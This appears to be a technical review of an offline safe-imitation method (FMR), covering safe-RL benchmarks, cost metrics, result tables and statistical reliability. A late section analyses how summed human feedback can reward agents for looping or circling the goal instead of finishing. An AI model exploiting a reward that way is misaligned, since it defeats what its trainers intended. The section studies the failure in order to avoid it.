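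The reward covers only the task. A separate cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The environment sets no limit on the total cost, because Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the designer. In their experiments, they allowed an average total of 25 per episode, or one unsafe step in 40.

They compared ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms with versions that respect the limit. One of these, PPO-Lagrangian, solves

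$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on cost, which rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24 per cent of the return of plain PPO, which ignores cost. Its excess over the limit was only 2.6 per cent as large. The tasks therefore involve a real conflict between reward and safety.

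Ray and colleagues prefer a limit to a fixed penalty because nobody can work out the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. FMR's correction strength is a fixed penalty of this kind, and its strongest setting did reduce success on the wall-hugging route.

### Constraints and learning from people

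Some researchers doubt that constraints help with alignment, because someone still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong, just as they may with the reward function. The alternative is to use people's choices, judgements or behaviour to learn what they want.

Ray and colleagues reply that the two approaches are compatible, because methods that learn reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. They also conjecture that a specification is easier to learn when it is divided into "do"s and "don't"s. For example, a robot's reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. They do not test either idea, but they recommend Safety Gym for studying requirements that an agent has to infer from people.

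FMR partly tests this proposal. The aligned demonstrations show the agent what to do, and the negative labels mark what to avoid. But FMR puts both into a single policy and doesn't learn a separate cost function that a designer could reuse for another task.

### Safety-Gymnasium and its speed limits

Safety Gym relied on a software library that received no updates after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt it as Safety-Gymnasium, which runs directly on the current version of the physics simulator. They also added more robots, camera input and tasks with several agents.

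In some of the new tasks, robots walk, hop or swim under a speed limit. The reward encourages speed, but each step over the limit adds 1 to the cost. This conflict is more constant than in navigation, where a robot can often make progress without going near a hazard. In Ji and colleagues' tests, plain PPO had a total cost per episode of 543 on Hopper, 900 on Walker2D and 171 on Swimmer, against a cost limit of 25. Across the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent.

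In Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, each speed limit is half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps, according to the benchmark's documentation. The limits are therefore a convention that ensures a fast agent will break them, not a measure of physical danger. They also changed between versions. Hopper's rose from 0.37 to 0.74 and Swimmer's from 0.05 to 0.23, so two studies of the same task may have used different limits.

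### DSRL and normalised cost

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium provide environments but no recordings for offline training. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) supplied recordings in DSRL, a collection of 38 datasets with more than 75,000 trajectories in total. Twenty-one of the datasets come from Safety-Gymnasium.

Liu and colleagues produced them by training safe reinforcement learning agents under many cost limits and pooling the trajectories. They then removed trajectories with similar combinations of reward and cost, so that cautious and reckless behaviour are both well represented. Every recorded step includes its reward and cost.

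DSRL reports a *normalised cost*, the average total cost of an episode divided by the limit:

$$C_{norm}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}.$$

Here $C_\pi$ is the policy's total cost, $\kappa$ is the limit, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1. The result depends heavily on the limit. A policy that averages 15 unsafe steps per episode has a normalised cost of 0.6 with a limit of 25, but 1.5 with a limit of 10.

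Liu and colleagues also tested behavioural cloning, once on all the trajectories and once on only those that met the limit. On the 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks in their main comparison, discarding the unsafe trajectories reduced the average normalised cost from 2.30 to 0.60 and the normalised reward from 0.34 to 0.27. On Walker2D it reduced the cost from 3.88 to 0.04 with no loss of reward. Discarding unsafe trajectories can be enough when safe ones are plentiful. FMR is meant for cases where safe trajectories are scarce and unsafe ones may contain useful stretches.

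Poole and Lee did not use DSRL, although it covers Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2D. Its velocity datasets average about 2,300 trajectories each, compared with the 100 Poole and Lee collected per task. The actions in DSRL are also continuous, while theirs come from a finite list.

### Recent evidence on the benchmarks' limits

Researchers now often use stricter cost limits than the original 25. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, allow a total cost of 5 per episode in the velocity tasks and 10 in navigation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also uses 10 for its Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A policy that counted as safe under the 2019 limit may therefore fail under these newer ones.

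The same paper points out that the DSRL criterion applies to the average cost per episode and does not require every state to be safe. If nine episodes have no cost and the tenth has a cost of 90, the average is 9, which meets a limit of 10, even though the tenth episode might be the only one that matters for a real robot.

A low cost can also mean that the agent can barely do the task. None of the algorithms that Li and colleagues compared with their own could make a humanoid robot walk fast enough to reach the speed limit, so its cost stayed close to zero. Similarly, in Safety Gym's original results, PPO-Lagrangian almost satisfied the constraint on the six environments with the four-legged robot but earned practically no return.

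Li and colleagues found that the main difficulty in navigation was that costs are rare. Their agents underestimated future cost early in training, and this mattered more than how they explored. FMR avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate future cost, but its labels can only correct mistakes that appear in the recordings.

Results on these tasks are also limited evidence about real use. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints leave out many human concerns, such as those that arise when people and machines work together, and that simulation results may not carry over to complex real settings.

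### PathM and PathBB: two routes among hidden hazards

Poole and Lee's navigation task differs from Safety-Gymnasium's in two main ways. The goal and the hazards stay in the same place in every episode, and the lidar detects the goal and the outer walls but not the hazards.

PathM follows the corridor, and PathBB follows the walls and enters the goal from below. Poole and Lee marked out each route with hazards. Some hazards are floor areas the agent can cross, and others are walls that block it. In PathBB, hazard walls around the goal force the agent to enter from below. Each violation adds a cost of 1.

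Hazards in Safety Gym are normally obstacles that the agent should learn to recognise and avoid anywhere. When they are hidden from the agent, they instead represent a preference about the route, which the agent can learn only from the demonstrations and labels. The agent can still roughly estimate its position from the walls and the goal, so it can learn which way to go from each part of the arena.

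The fixed layout also removes a safeguard against memorisation. An agent could do well by learning a rule for each part of this arena. That is reasonable if the designer wants one route, but success in this arena is no evidence that the agent would avoid hazards in a new one.

### SlowHop, SlowSwim and SlowWalk: three gaits under a speed limit

The other three tasks use Safety-Gymnasium's simulated robots, and the desired behaviour is a slower gait than the one that would earn the most reward. In SlowHop, a one-legged robot hops slowly, with brief pauses. In SlowSwim, a jointed swimmer moves with smaller waves than usual, and in SlowWalk, a two-legged robot walks instead of running.

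Poole and Lee kept the benchmark's limit for only one of the three robots:

| Task | Robot | Default limit | Limit in Poole and Lee's main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowHop | Hopper | 0.7402 | 0.74 |
| SlowSwim | Swimmer | 0.2282 | 0.75 |
| SlowWalk | Walker2D | 2.3415 | 1.50 |

The main text gives speed limits of 0.74 for Hopper and 0.75 for Swimmer, but the captions of the speed plots swap them. The main text is more likely to be right about Hopper, because 0.74 matches the benchmark's default. The difference is too small to affect the broad results, but it could change the count for a robot that moves very close to the limit.

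The change to Swimmer is much larger. The new limit is over three times the default, and about 1.6 times the top speed of the PPO agent used to set that default. Poole and Lee's demonstrator can exceed the new limit, but the rule only restricts the fastest part of each stroke.

The aligned demonstrations would probably break the original speed limit. In the standard task, Swimmer's reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The demonstrations have an average return of 283, which over the usual 1,000 steps is an average speed of about 0.28, already above the default limit. SlowSwim results therefore can't be compared with published results for Safety-Gymnasium's Swimmer, even though both use the same robot and the same kind of cost.

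For Walker2D, the new limit is about a third lower than the default, so SlowWalk is stricter than the original task.

All five tasks replace continuous actions with a finite list. This makes it easier for people to record demonstrations, but no person recorded the locomotion demonstrations, so in those tasks the list mainly simplifies the problem for the algorithms. Walker2D's 729 actions come from six joints with three settings each ($3^6$). With the same three settings, Hopper's three joints would give 27 actions and Swimmer's two would give 9.

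### Who and what made the recordings

Each task has 50 aligned and 50 imperfect demonstrations:

| Task | Aligned demonstrations | Imperfect demonstrations | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | People steering along the corridor | People exploring and circling the goal | High |
| PathBB | People steering along the walls | The same 50 runs as for PathM | Low |
| SlowSwim | An agent trained with the cost | An agent trained without it, recorded every million steps | High |
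| SlowHop | An agent trained with the cost | An agent trained without it, recorded every million steps | Low |
| SlowWalk | An agent trained with the cost | An agent trained without it, recorded at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 million steps | Medium |

The aligned navigation runs never touch a hazard. In the imperfect runs, Poole and Lee had the operators circle the goal to make the objective harder to infer. This makes the imperfect data harder to use than ordinary failed attempts, which would usually head for the goal.

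The locomotion demonstrators are agents trained with SAC-Discrete, a reinforcement learning algorithm for finite sets of actions. For the aligned set, Poole and Lee included the cost in training, so the agent learned to stay under the limit. For the imperfect set, they trained agents on the reward alone and recorded them at several stages, from early attempts to fast, skilled movement. Training took 5 million steps for Swimmer and Hopper and 10 million for Walker2D.

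Walker2D's recording points were chosen to give data of higher quality but with less overlap with the aligned gait. Overlap therefore varies along with the robot, the number of actions, the labelling rule and the way the demonstrations were chosen. PathM and PathBB are the better comparison because they share the same robot and imperfect runs, although their hazards and human labels differ.

The aligned locomotion demonstrations occasionally break the speed limit. Their misalignment rates are 0.01 for SlowHop, 0.008 for SlowWalk and 0.00008 for SlowSwim. If every SlowSwim run lasts 1,000 steps, all 50 runs contain about four violations in total. An agent that copied the SlowHop demonstrations perfectly would have about 10 violations per 1,000 steps, twice the number that Li and colleagues allow in velocity tasks.

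### The misalignment rate

Poole and Lee measure alignment in an episode of $T$ steps as

$$\text{misalignment rate}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if step $t$ incurs a cost and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 400 steps and spends 30 of them in a hazard. Its misalignment rate is 30/400, or 0.075.

Suppose a second agent also spends 30 steps in a hazard, but misses the goal and circles on safe floor until step 1,000. Its rate is only 0.03, although it broke the rule just as often as the first agent and never reached the goal. If episodes end when the agent reaches the goal, the measure can therefore favour agents that wander safely over agents that finish quickly.

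The locomotion tasks have a similar problem. Poole and Lee divide each agent's return by the average return of the aligned demonstrations, which is 1,451 for SlowHop and 2,147 for SlowWalk. But the standard Hopper and Walker2D rewards include one point for every step the robot stays upright. If Poole and Lee kept that reward, a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 0.69 on SlowHop and 0.47 on SlowWalk, with a misalignment rate of zero. A normalised return of 0.7 on SlowHop could therefore mean the robot hardly moved. Swimmer has no such bonus, so a motionless swimmer scores close to zero.

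Unlike DSRL's normalised cost, the misalignment rate has no set threshold for acceptable performance. In a 1,000-step episode, a cost limit of 25 corresponds to a rate of 0.025, and a limit of 5 to 0.005. A method that reduces misalignment from 0.50 to 0.10 has removed four fifths of the violations, but the remaining 100 per episode are still four times the limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used. Judging whether a policy is acceptable therefore requires the remaining rate as well as the percentage reduction.

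### Cost as a measure of alignment

Poole and Lee argue for cost by pointing to problems with the alternatives. Return can't distinguish two policies that earn the same amount in different ways, such as by following the corridor to the goal or cutting through a hazard. Tests of learned reward models don't apply to methods without one, such as FMR and behavioural cloning. Cost works for any policy because the environment checks behaviour directly. It is also absolute, so an agent can't get a good result merely by being less bad than another.

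These are good reasons to use cost in a controlled comparison. The main objection is that cost measures violations of a rule the designer could already write down. If a program can detect every violation, the designer could use it to label the recordings, or train with the constraint directly, as Poole and Lee did to make their aligned locomotion data. Human judgements are most useful when nobody can write such a program.

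This objection limits what the results can show, but it doesn't make the test invalid, because an experiment needs a known answer to check against. Success here is evidence that FMR can teach a simple rule about position or speed when the labels are mostly right. People would find it harder to consistently label vaguer preferences, such as driving considerately.

The navigation tasks come closer to that situation, because a person judged the runs by their route while the environment counted hazard violations. An agent heading out of the corridor could get a bad label before it entered a hazard. However, the labels and the violation count may not be fully independent. The simulator shows a red sphere around the agent while it is in a hazard, and if the evaluator's replay included the sphere, the evaluator may have based some labels on it.

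In the locomotion tasks, the same cost generates the labels, measures the result, and helps train the aligned demonstrator. A reduction in misalignment on these tasks therefore mainly shows that FMR can pass information from the labels into the policy.

The rate also counts all violations equally, however serious they are. A hopper moving at 0.75 and one moving at 1.5 both get a cost of 1 per step, although the first is barely over the limit and the second is at twice the limit. Clipping the edge of a hazard counts the same as driving through its centre. Reporting the average excess speed, or how far the agent strayed from the route, would help separate small violations from large ones.

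Finally, the rate counts unwanted behaviour only where the designer placed a hazard or set a limit. An agent that circles inside the PathM corridor has a rate of zero, even though nobody would want this. The rate also depends on how much of the floor the hazards cover, so two agents with a rate of 0.10, one on PathM and one on PathBB, may not have strayed equally far.

### A test of finished policies, not of safe exploration

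Safety Gym's original purpose was to study *safe exploration*, which means avoiding harm while the agent is still learning by trial and error. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues measure this by dividing the total cost incurred during training by the number of training steps. The formula is almost the same as Poole and Lee's, but it includes every mistake the agent makes while learning.

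Poole and Lee's agents train on recordings for a million batches, without exploring. Every 10,000 batches, the researchers run each agent in the environment for 50 episodes to evaluate it, but don't add those episodes to the training data. Each final score averages the last 10 evaluations of five separately trained agents, or 2,500 episodes, so it describes policies at or near the end of training.

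*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark comparisons in safe reinforcement learning consider only the return and cost of the final policy. This is the natural test for offline imitation, because the agent can't cause an accident before it is deployed.

The agents that produced the imperfect demonstrations for the locomotion tasks learned by trial and error over millions of steps, with no penalty for breaking the speed limit. This was harmless in simulation, but collecting such data with a physical robot could be the most dangerous part of the process, and the misalignment rate would not include that danger.

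## Measured effects on misalignment and task success

Poole and Lee trained cloning, IQ-Learn, DemoDICE and ReCOIL with and without FMR on all five tasks, at data ratios of 50-50, 25-50 and 10-50. They repeated each combination with five random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights. This gave 600 trained agents in the main experiment. Scores are again averages over the last ten evaluations.

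The table gives the results at 25-50. In each cell, the first number is the score without FMR and the second is the score with it. A return of 1 equals the average return of the aligned demonstrations.

| Task and measure | Cloning | IQ-Learn | DemoDICE | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM, success | 0.37 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.81 | 0.43 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.97 |
| PathM, misalignment | 0.42 → 0.10 | 0.42 → 0.14 | 0.39 → 0.07 | 0.12 → 0.01 |
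| PathBB, success | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.88 |
| PathBB, misalignment | 0.39 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| SlowSwim, return | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| SlowSwim, misalignment | 0.18 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.004 → 0.0004 |
| SlowHop, return | 1.26 → 1.05 | 1.27 → 1.09 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 1.07 → 1.00 |
| SlowHop, misalignment | 0.51 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.06 | 0.14 → 0.05 |
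| SlowWalk, return | 0.99 → 0.79 | 1.06 → 0.86 | 0.62 → 0.81 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| SlowWalk, misalignment | 0.42 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.24 → 0.06 |

Misalignment fell in all 20 comparisons. Success rose in all eight navigation comparisons, but the effect on return in the locomotion tasks was mixed.

### Navigation

The navigation results matter most for practical use because a person supplied the labels. On PathM, after correction, cloning reached the goal in 88 per cent of episodes, up from 37 per cent, and its misalignment rate fell from 0.42 to 0.10. IQ-Learn and DemoDICE improved by similar amounts.

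Even without labels, ReCOIL was much better, so it had less room to improve. At 10-50, FMR raised ReCOIL's success rate on PathM from 0.855 to 0.947 and cut its misalignment rate from 0.150 to 0.020. On PathBB, misalignment fell from 0.237 to 0.097 and success rose from 0.592 to 0.708, which means the agent still missed the goal in 29 per cent of episodes.

The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the labels. At 25-50, ReCOIL without labels did about as well on PathM as cloning with FMR. Its misalignment rate was lower than that of cloning with FMR on PathBB, SlowSwim and SlowHop, and slightly higher on SlowWalk. Someone with a cloned policy and 50 imperfect recordings should probably try a better algorithm before paying for labels. ReCOIL with FMR had the lowest misalignment rate on every task in the table, so the two improvements also combine well. But ReCOIL's scores have varied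 a lot between papers, so it may not have the same advantage elsewhere.

Poole and Lee describe FMR as robust when aligned demonstrations are scarce. That description fits PathM, where cutting the aligned recordings from 50 to 10 lowered ReCOIL's success rate by 10 percentage points without FMR and 4 points with it. On PathBB, the same cut lowered it by 19 points without FMR and 21 with it. FMR improved the agent at every ratio on that route, but didn't make it less dependent on aligned data. For cloning on PathBB, FMR roughly halved misalignment at 50-50 and 25-50, but reduced it by only a quarter at 10-50, from 0.44 to 0.33.

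### Locomotion

SlowSwim was the easiest of the three locomotion tasks. Returns were close to 1 with or without FMR, so the labels mainly affected speeding. Plain cloning's misalignment rate rose from 0.15 to 0.23 as the number of aligned demonstrations fell from 50 to 10, while the rate with FMR stayed between 0.02 and 0.03.

On SlowHop, a lower return can be an improvement, because cloning and IQ-Learn earned their high returns by hopping too fast. FMR lowered the return to 1.05 for cloning and 1.09 for IQ-Learn, but the corrected policies still broke the speed limit in about 20 per cent and 24 per cent of their steps, respectively.

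In SlowWalk, the correction could reduce return. At the 25-50 ratio, cloning and IQ-Learn each lost 0.20 of return and ended well below the aligned demonstrations, although part of the lost return had come from speeding. ReCOIL kept its return at that ratio. At 10-50, its misalignment rate fell from 0.344 to 0.165, which means it was still speeding in about one step in six, and its return fell from 0.746 to 0.690.

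The clearest failure was DemoDICE on SlowWalk at 10-50. FMR hardly reduced its misalignment, and its return fell from 0.39 to 0.33. A motionless robot would earn about 0.47 if the usual bonus for staying upright applies, so this robot probably fell over in many episodes. Poole and Lee attribute the failure to the large number of actions and suggest that better tuning of DemoDICE might help. That is plausible, because DemoDICE was already doing badly at this ratio without FMR. A robot that has not learned to walk from the underlying algorithm can't easily learn it from labels that discourage speeding and falling.

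### Differences besides the labels

FMR's results on SlowWalk use two non-default settings, $\alpha=2$ and positive labels on the aligned demonstrations. Poole and Lee don't report full results at the default settings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on these changes.

Cloning and IQ-Learn otherwise treat all recordings alike, so the positive labels on every aligned step also gave them information about which recordings were aligned. Some of their improvement on SlowWalk may come from this information rather than from judgements of the imperfect recordings. DemoDICE and ReCOIL already have this information without the labels.

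A second difference is in the *learning rate*, the size of each training update. When Poole and Lee repeated aligned recordings to balance the data, they used cosine decay, which gradually shrinks the learning rate, for DemoDICE and ReCOIL with FMR. They did not use it without FMR, where they report that it brought no significant benefit. If the decay runs to zero over the whole of training, updates during the last ten evaluations are at most about 2 per cent of their original size, so the final policy changes very little between evaluations.

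This probably explains only a small part of the results. At 50-50 there was no repetition, so there was no reason to use the decay, but FMR still cut ReCOIL's misalignment rate from 0.113 to 0.015 on PathM and from 0.153 to 0.048 on PathBB. Cloning and IQ-Learn also improved greatly without the decay.

### Checking the headline reductions

Poole and Lee summarise their results as percentage reductions in misalignment. Most of these are close to the figures in their detailed tables, but the percentages are best-case results.

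For ReCOIL on PathM, the reported reduction of up to 92 per cent follows from the rounded rates at the 25-50 ratio, 0.12 and 0.01. The three-decimal rates, 0.123 and 0.014, give 89 per cent, and the other two ratios give 87 per cent. On PathBB, rounding understates the maximum reduction, which is reported as 67 per cent but is 69 per cent using the more precise rates at 50-50. The reductions at 25-50 and 10-50 are 53 and 59 per cent.

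The largest reduction in misalignment rate, 98 per cent, appears in the abstract and comes from SlowSwim. Only DemoDICE at 50-50 could have produced it. Its misalignment rate fell from 0.04 to a value that rounds to zero, and a 98 per cent reduction would leave about 0.0008. ReCOIL's largest reduction on this task was about 95 per cent, from 0.018 to 0.0009 at 10-50.

A percentage can make a small change look more important than a large one. A fall from 0.04 to 0.0008 violations per step is a 98 per cent reduction, but it removes only about 39 violations per 1,000 steps. Cloning's 76 per cent reduction on PathM at 25-50 removed about 320 per 1,000 steps.

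Poole and Lee's tables don't support their statement that FMR reduced misalignment on SlowHop by 75 per cent across all ratios and algorithms. Misalignment fell by 75 per cent for DemoDICE at 25-50, but by 61 per cent for cloning at that ratio and by 51 to 59 per cent for IQ-Learn across the three ratios. For ReCOIL, it fell by 42 per cent at 50-50, 66 per cent at 25-50 and 58 per cent at 10-50.

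The reported maximum reduction of 76 per cent is about right for ReCOIL on SlowWalk. The reductions were 76 per cent at 50-50 and 77 per cent at 25-50, but only 52 per cent at 10-50, where aligned data were scarcest.

Even after these reductions, few policies would meet a limit of 25 violations per 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.025. At 25-50, only one of the 20 agents in the table was below that rate without FMR, and three were below it with FMR: ReCOIL on PathM, and DemoDICE and ReCOIL on SlowSwim.

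### What the ± figures measure

Poole and Lee's tables give each score as a mean and a standard deviation. ReCOIL with FMR at 10-50, for example, has a success rate of 0.947 ± 0.224 on PathM. This looks like a large uncertainty, but it is only the spread between individual episodes. An episode counts as 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and for a success rate $p$ the standard deviation of such scores is always

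$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}=\sqrt{0.947\times0.053}=0.224.$$

The standard deviation therefore adds no information to the success rate. If five trained agents each reach the goal in 60 per cent of episodes, the success rate is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Both figures are the same if three agents always reach the goal and two never do, but the training method is then far less reliable.

The standard deviations for misalignment are more informative. ReCOIL with FMR has a misalignment rate of 0.020 ± 0.092 on PathM at 10-50. Since a rate can't be negative, a spread this much larger than the mean implies that most episodes have few or no violations and a few have many. For example, both numbers would fit if 4.5 per cent of episodes had a rate of 0.44 and the rest had no violations. The agent missed the goal in 5.3 per cent of episodes, so most of the remaining misalignment may come from those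 episodes.

The uncertainty of an average is a different quantity. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual approximate 95 per cent confidence interval as

$$\mu\pm1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between independent training runs and $n$ is the number of runs. Here $n$ is 5, even though each score covers 2,500 episodes, because episodes from the same agent share its faults. With so few runs, the multiplier should also be about 2.78 instead of 1.96.

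The tables don't include the standard deviation between runs, so readers can't calculate this interval from them. Poole and Lee's bar charts have 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the captions don't specify whether they treat runs or single episodes as independent. Treating episodes as independent would make the intervals much too narrow.

Averaging the last ten evaluations reduces the effect of fluctuations in an agent's score from one evaluation to the next. Seo and colleagues evaluated only the final version of each agent, with 50 episodes and five seeds, so their scores are more exposed to these fluctuations. Neither procedure does much about differences between training runs, which only more seeds can average out. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, found real variation in final success between seeds.

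### How certain the improvements are

Data from other experiments give a rough idea of how large an improvement has to be before five seeds can detect it. The standard calculation for the number of seeds per method is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between two methods. It gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, measured a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. At that level, a 5-point improvement needs 16 seeds per method and a 2-point improvement needs 99.

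With five seeds, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 9 points. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) is a closer comparison because it studied agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. Its average variances between seeds, 0.001 to 0.006, correspond to standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.08, or smallest detectable differences of roughly 6 to 14 points.

By this standard, cloning's 51-point improvement on PathM is far too large to be chance. ReCOIL improved success on PathM by 4, 6 and 9 points at the three ratios, and any of these gains could be noise. Its improvements on PathBB, between 12 and 16 points, are near or above the top of the range.

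Safety benchmarks can be noisier. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained safe reinforcement learning agents with up to 20 seeds per task. With five seeds, the 95 per cent interval averaged ±22 per cent of the mean. For ReCOIL's return of 0.746 on SlowWalk at 10-50, that would be about ±0.16, so the drop to 0.690 could easily be chance. They also found tasks where three runs happened to agree, which made the interval misleadingly narrow. Their agents learned by trial and error, so these figures are only a rough guide to offline training.

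Comparing averages from a few runs is risky. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparing the averages of five runs per game produced false positives more than half the time. The analysis recommends the *interquartile mean*, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the runs before averaging. A measure like this would help show whether a single failed run caused the odd misalignment rate of 0.191 in Poole and Lee's test of $\beta$.

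The strongest evidence for FMR is therefore that misalignment fell in all 20 of the table's comparisons. If FMR had no effect, misalignment would be as likely to rise as to fall in each one, and the chance of 20 falls would be about one in a million. The overall reduction is thus very unlikely to be due to chance differences between seeds, but the comparisons don't show whether the labels or the other training differences caused it.

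Poole and Lee's additional experiments also support the PathBB result at 10-50, where noise is a particular concern. They retrained ReCOIL with FMR twice, first using the equivalent formula for continuous actions and then without positive labels. Including the original runs, the three sets had misalignment rates of 0.097, 0.109 and 0.134, all well below the 0.237 of ReCOIL alone. Their success rates were 0.708, 0.706 and 0.746, compared with 0.592 for ReCOIL alone. The first two sets may share random seeds, so they may not be fully independent.

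The runs without positive labels also suggest that most of the benefit comes from the negative labels. On PathM at 10-50, removing the positive labels lowered success only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.933, and lowered misalignment from 0.020 to 0.007. On PathBB, both success and misalignment rose slightly, but these differences are small enough to be noise.

More seeds would make all these estimates more precise but would not show how well FMR works with different recordings or a different evaluator. *Memory or a Clock?* raises a similar problem, since the number of test maps limits any conclusion about new ones. Poole and Lee's navigation results all come from one arena and one set of 50 imperfect runs. Repeating the experiment with labels from several people would test how much the improvement depends on who does the labelling.

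## The same labels used as rewards or as preferences

FMR applies each label to a single action. Poole and Lee compared it with two other ways of using the same labels. Dual Value Learning (DVL) treats each label as a reward and adds up the labels that follow an action. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) adds up the labels in each stretch of behaviour and uses the totals to rank one stretch against another.

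### Labels as rewards

DVL is an offline reinforcement learning method, so it normally trains on recordings that include a reward for every step. It comes from the same paper by Sikchi and colleagues that introduced ReCOIL. Poole and Lee put the label $h(s,a)$ where the reward would go. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Fit $Q(s,a)$ to $h(s,a)+\gamma V(s')$, the label plus the discounted value of the next state.
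2. Fit $V(s)$ to a cautious estimate of the highest $Q$ among the recorded actions.
3. Run weighted cloning, with the same kind of weights as ReCOIL.

The main difference is that ReCOIL's scores depend on whether a step comes from the aligned or the imperfect recordings. DVL doesn't have that information, so it treats an unlabelled aligned step no better than an unlabelled wandering one. Poole and Lee therefore gave DVL and CPL a positive label on every aligned step. Without these extra labels, both methods could do much worse.

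DVL learns well from genuine rewards. In Sikchi and colleagues' tests on one standard set of mixed-quality hopper recordings, the version that Poole and Lee chose scored 90.7, against 18.1 for cloning. But an evaluation already reflects where an action leads, so adding up later labels counts the consequences twice. Suppose an action labelled −1 leads to ten steps labelled +1. With $\gamma=0.99$, its Q-value is about 8.5, while a neutral action followed by unlabelled steps has a Q-value of 0. DVL would copy the bad action far more heavily, although the evaluator saw what followed and still called it bad.

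### Loops that collect praise

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* that people's feedback can produce a net reward for going in circles. They asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to reach a house by a path, without stepping in the garden. Each person rated 24 single moves on a scale from −1 to +1. They then added up the ratings for a six-move loop along the path and back through the garden to the starting tile.

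Total feedback for the loop averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that maximised total feedback could therefore do better by circling than by going inside. A group of 17 praised steps along the path even when the dog was walking away from the door, so with their ratings it could have collected praise even more simply, by pacing back and forth.

When asked, 92 per cent of participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they hadn't simply assumed that dogs ignore later rewards. They seem to have used praise to tell the dog that a move was right, without intending the praise to accumulate. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later drew the same conclusion in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

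In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. Their praise for correct steps declined as the dog improved but stayed positive. On the last day the dog walked the loop, which still earned +0.67 on average and had a positive total for 24 of the 37 people. Declining praise is a separate problem for a method that adds up feedback, because a perfect run late in training can earn less than a clumsy early one. The decline fits the advantage model behind COACH, although *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* notes that tiredness could also explain it. If an evaluator rated recordings, the decline would follow the order in which they watched them.

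In the navigation task, an agent could collect more reward by circling the goal than by reaching it. All 50 imperfect runs circle the goal, and the PathM labels encourage movement towards the goal or back towards the middle. Suppose circling earns an average label of 0.2 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, circling forever gives a discounted return of $0.2/0.01=20$. If reaching the goal ends the episode, an agent that earns +1 on every step gets only 18.2 from 20 steps away and 9.6 from 10 steps away, so the incentive to finish weakens as it gets closer.

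Summing labels can work if they are complete and consistent. Shah and colleagues prove that when every correct action receives 1 and every other action receives 0, the policy with the highest discounted total is the one the trainer intended. Their proof assumes that this policy receives 1 at every step forever. If the episode ends at the goal, the rewards stop, and a policy that loops instead can accumulate a higher total. Labels of 0 for correct actions and −1 for wrong ones would avoid the problem, because no loop could total more than zero, but the evaluator would have to mark every mistake.

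### Labels as preferences

Most methods that learn from preferences first fit a reward to people's choices and then run reinforcement learning on it. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues train the policy directly on the choices. They assume that people prefer the segment with less *regret*, meaning the one whose actions are closer to the best available. Regret can distinguish segments that total reward can't. If the only reward is at the goal, two segments that don't reach it both earn zero, even if one heads towards the goal and the other away from it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested regret and total reward against people's actual choices, and regret described the choices better.

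In the entropy-regularised reinforcement learning that Hejna and colleagues use, the advantage of an action under the best policy is proportional to the logarithm of its probability. CPL can therefore score a segment by how likely the policy makes its actions:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)}+e^{S(B)}},\qquad S(A)=\zeta\sum_{t\in A}\gamma^{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\zeta$ is a scale setting called the temperature. The loss is $-\log P(A\succ B)$ when A is the preferred segment.

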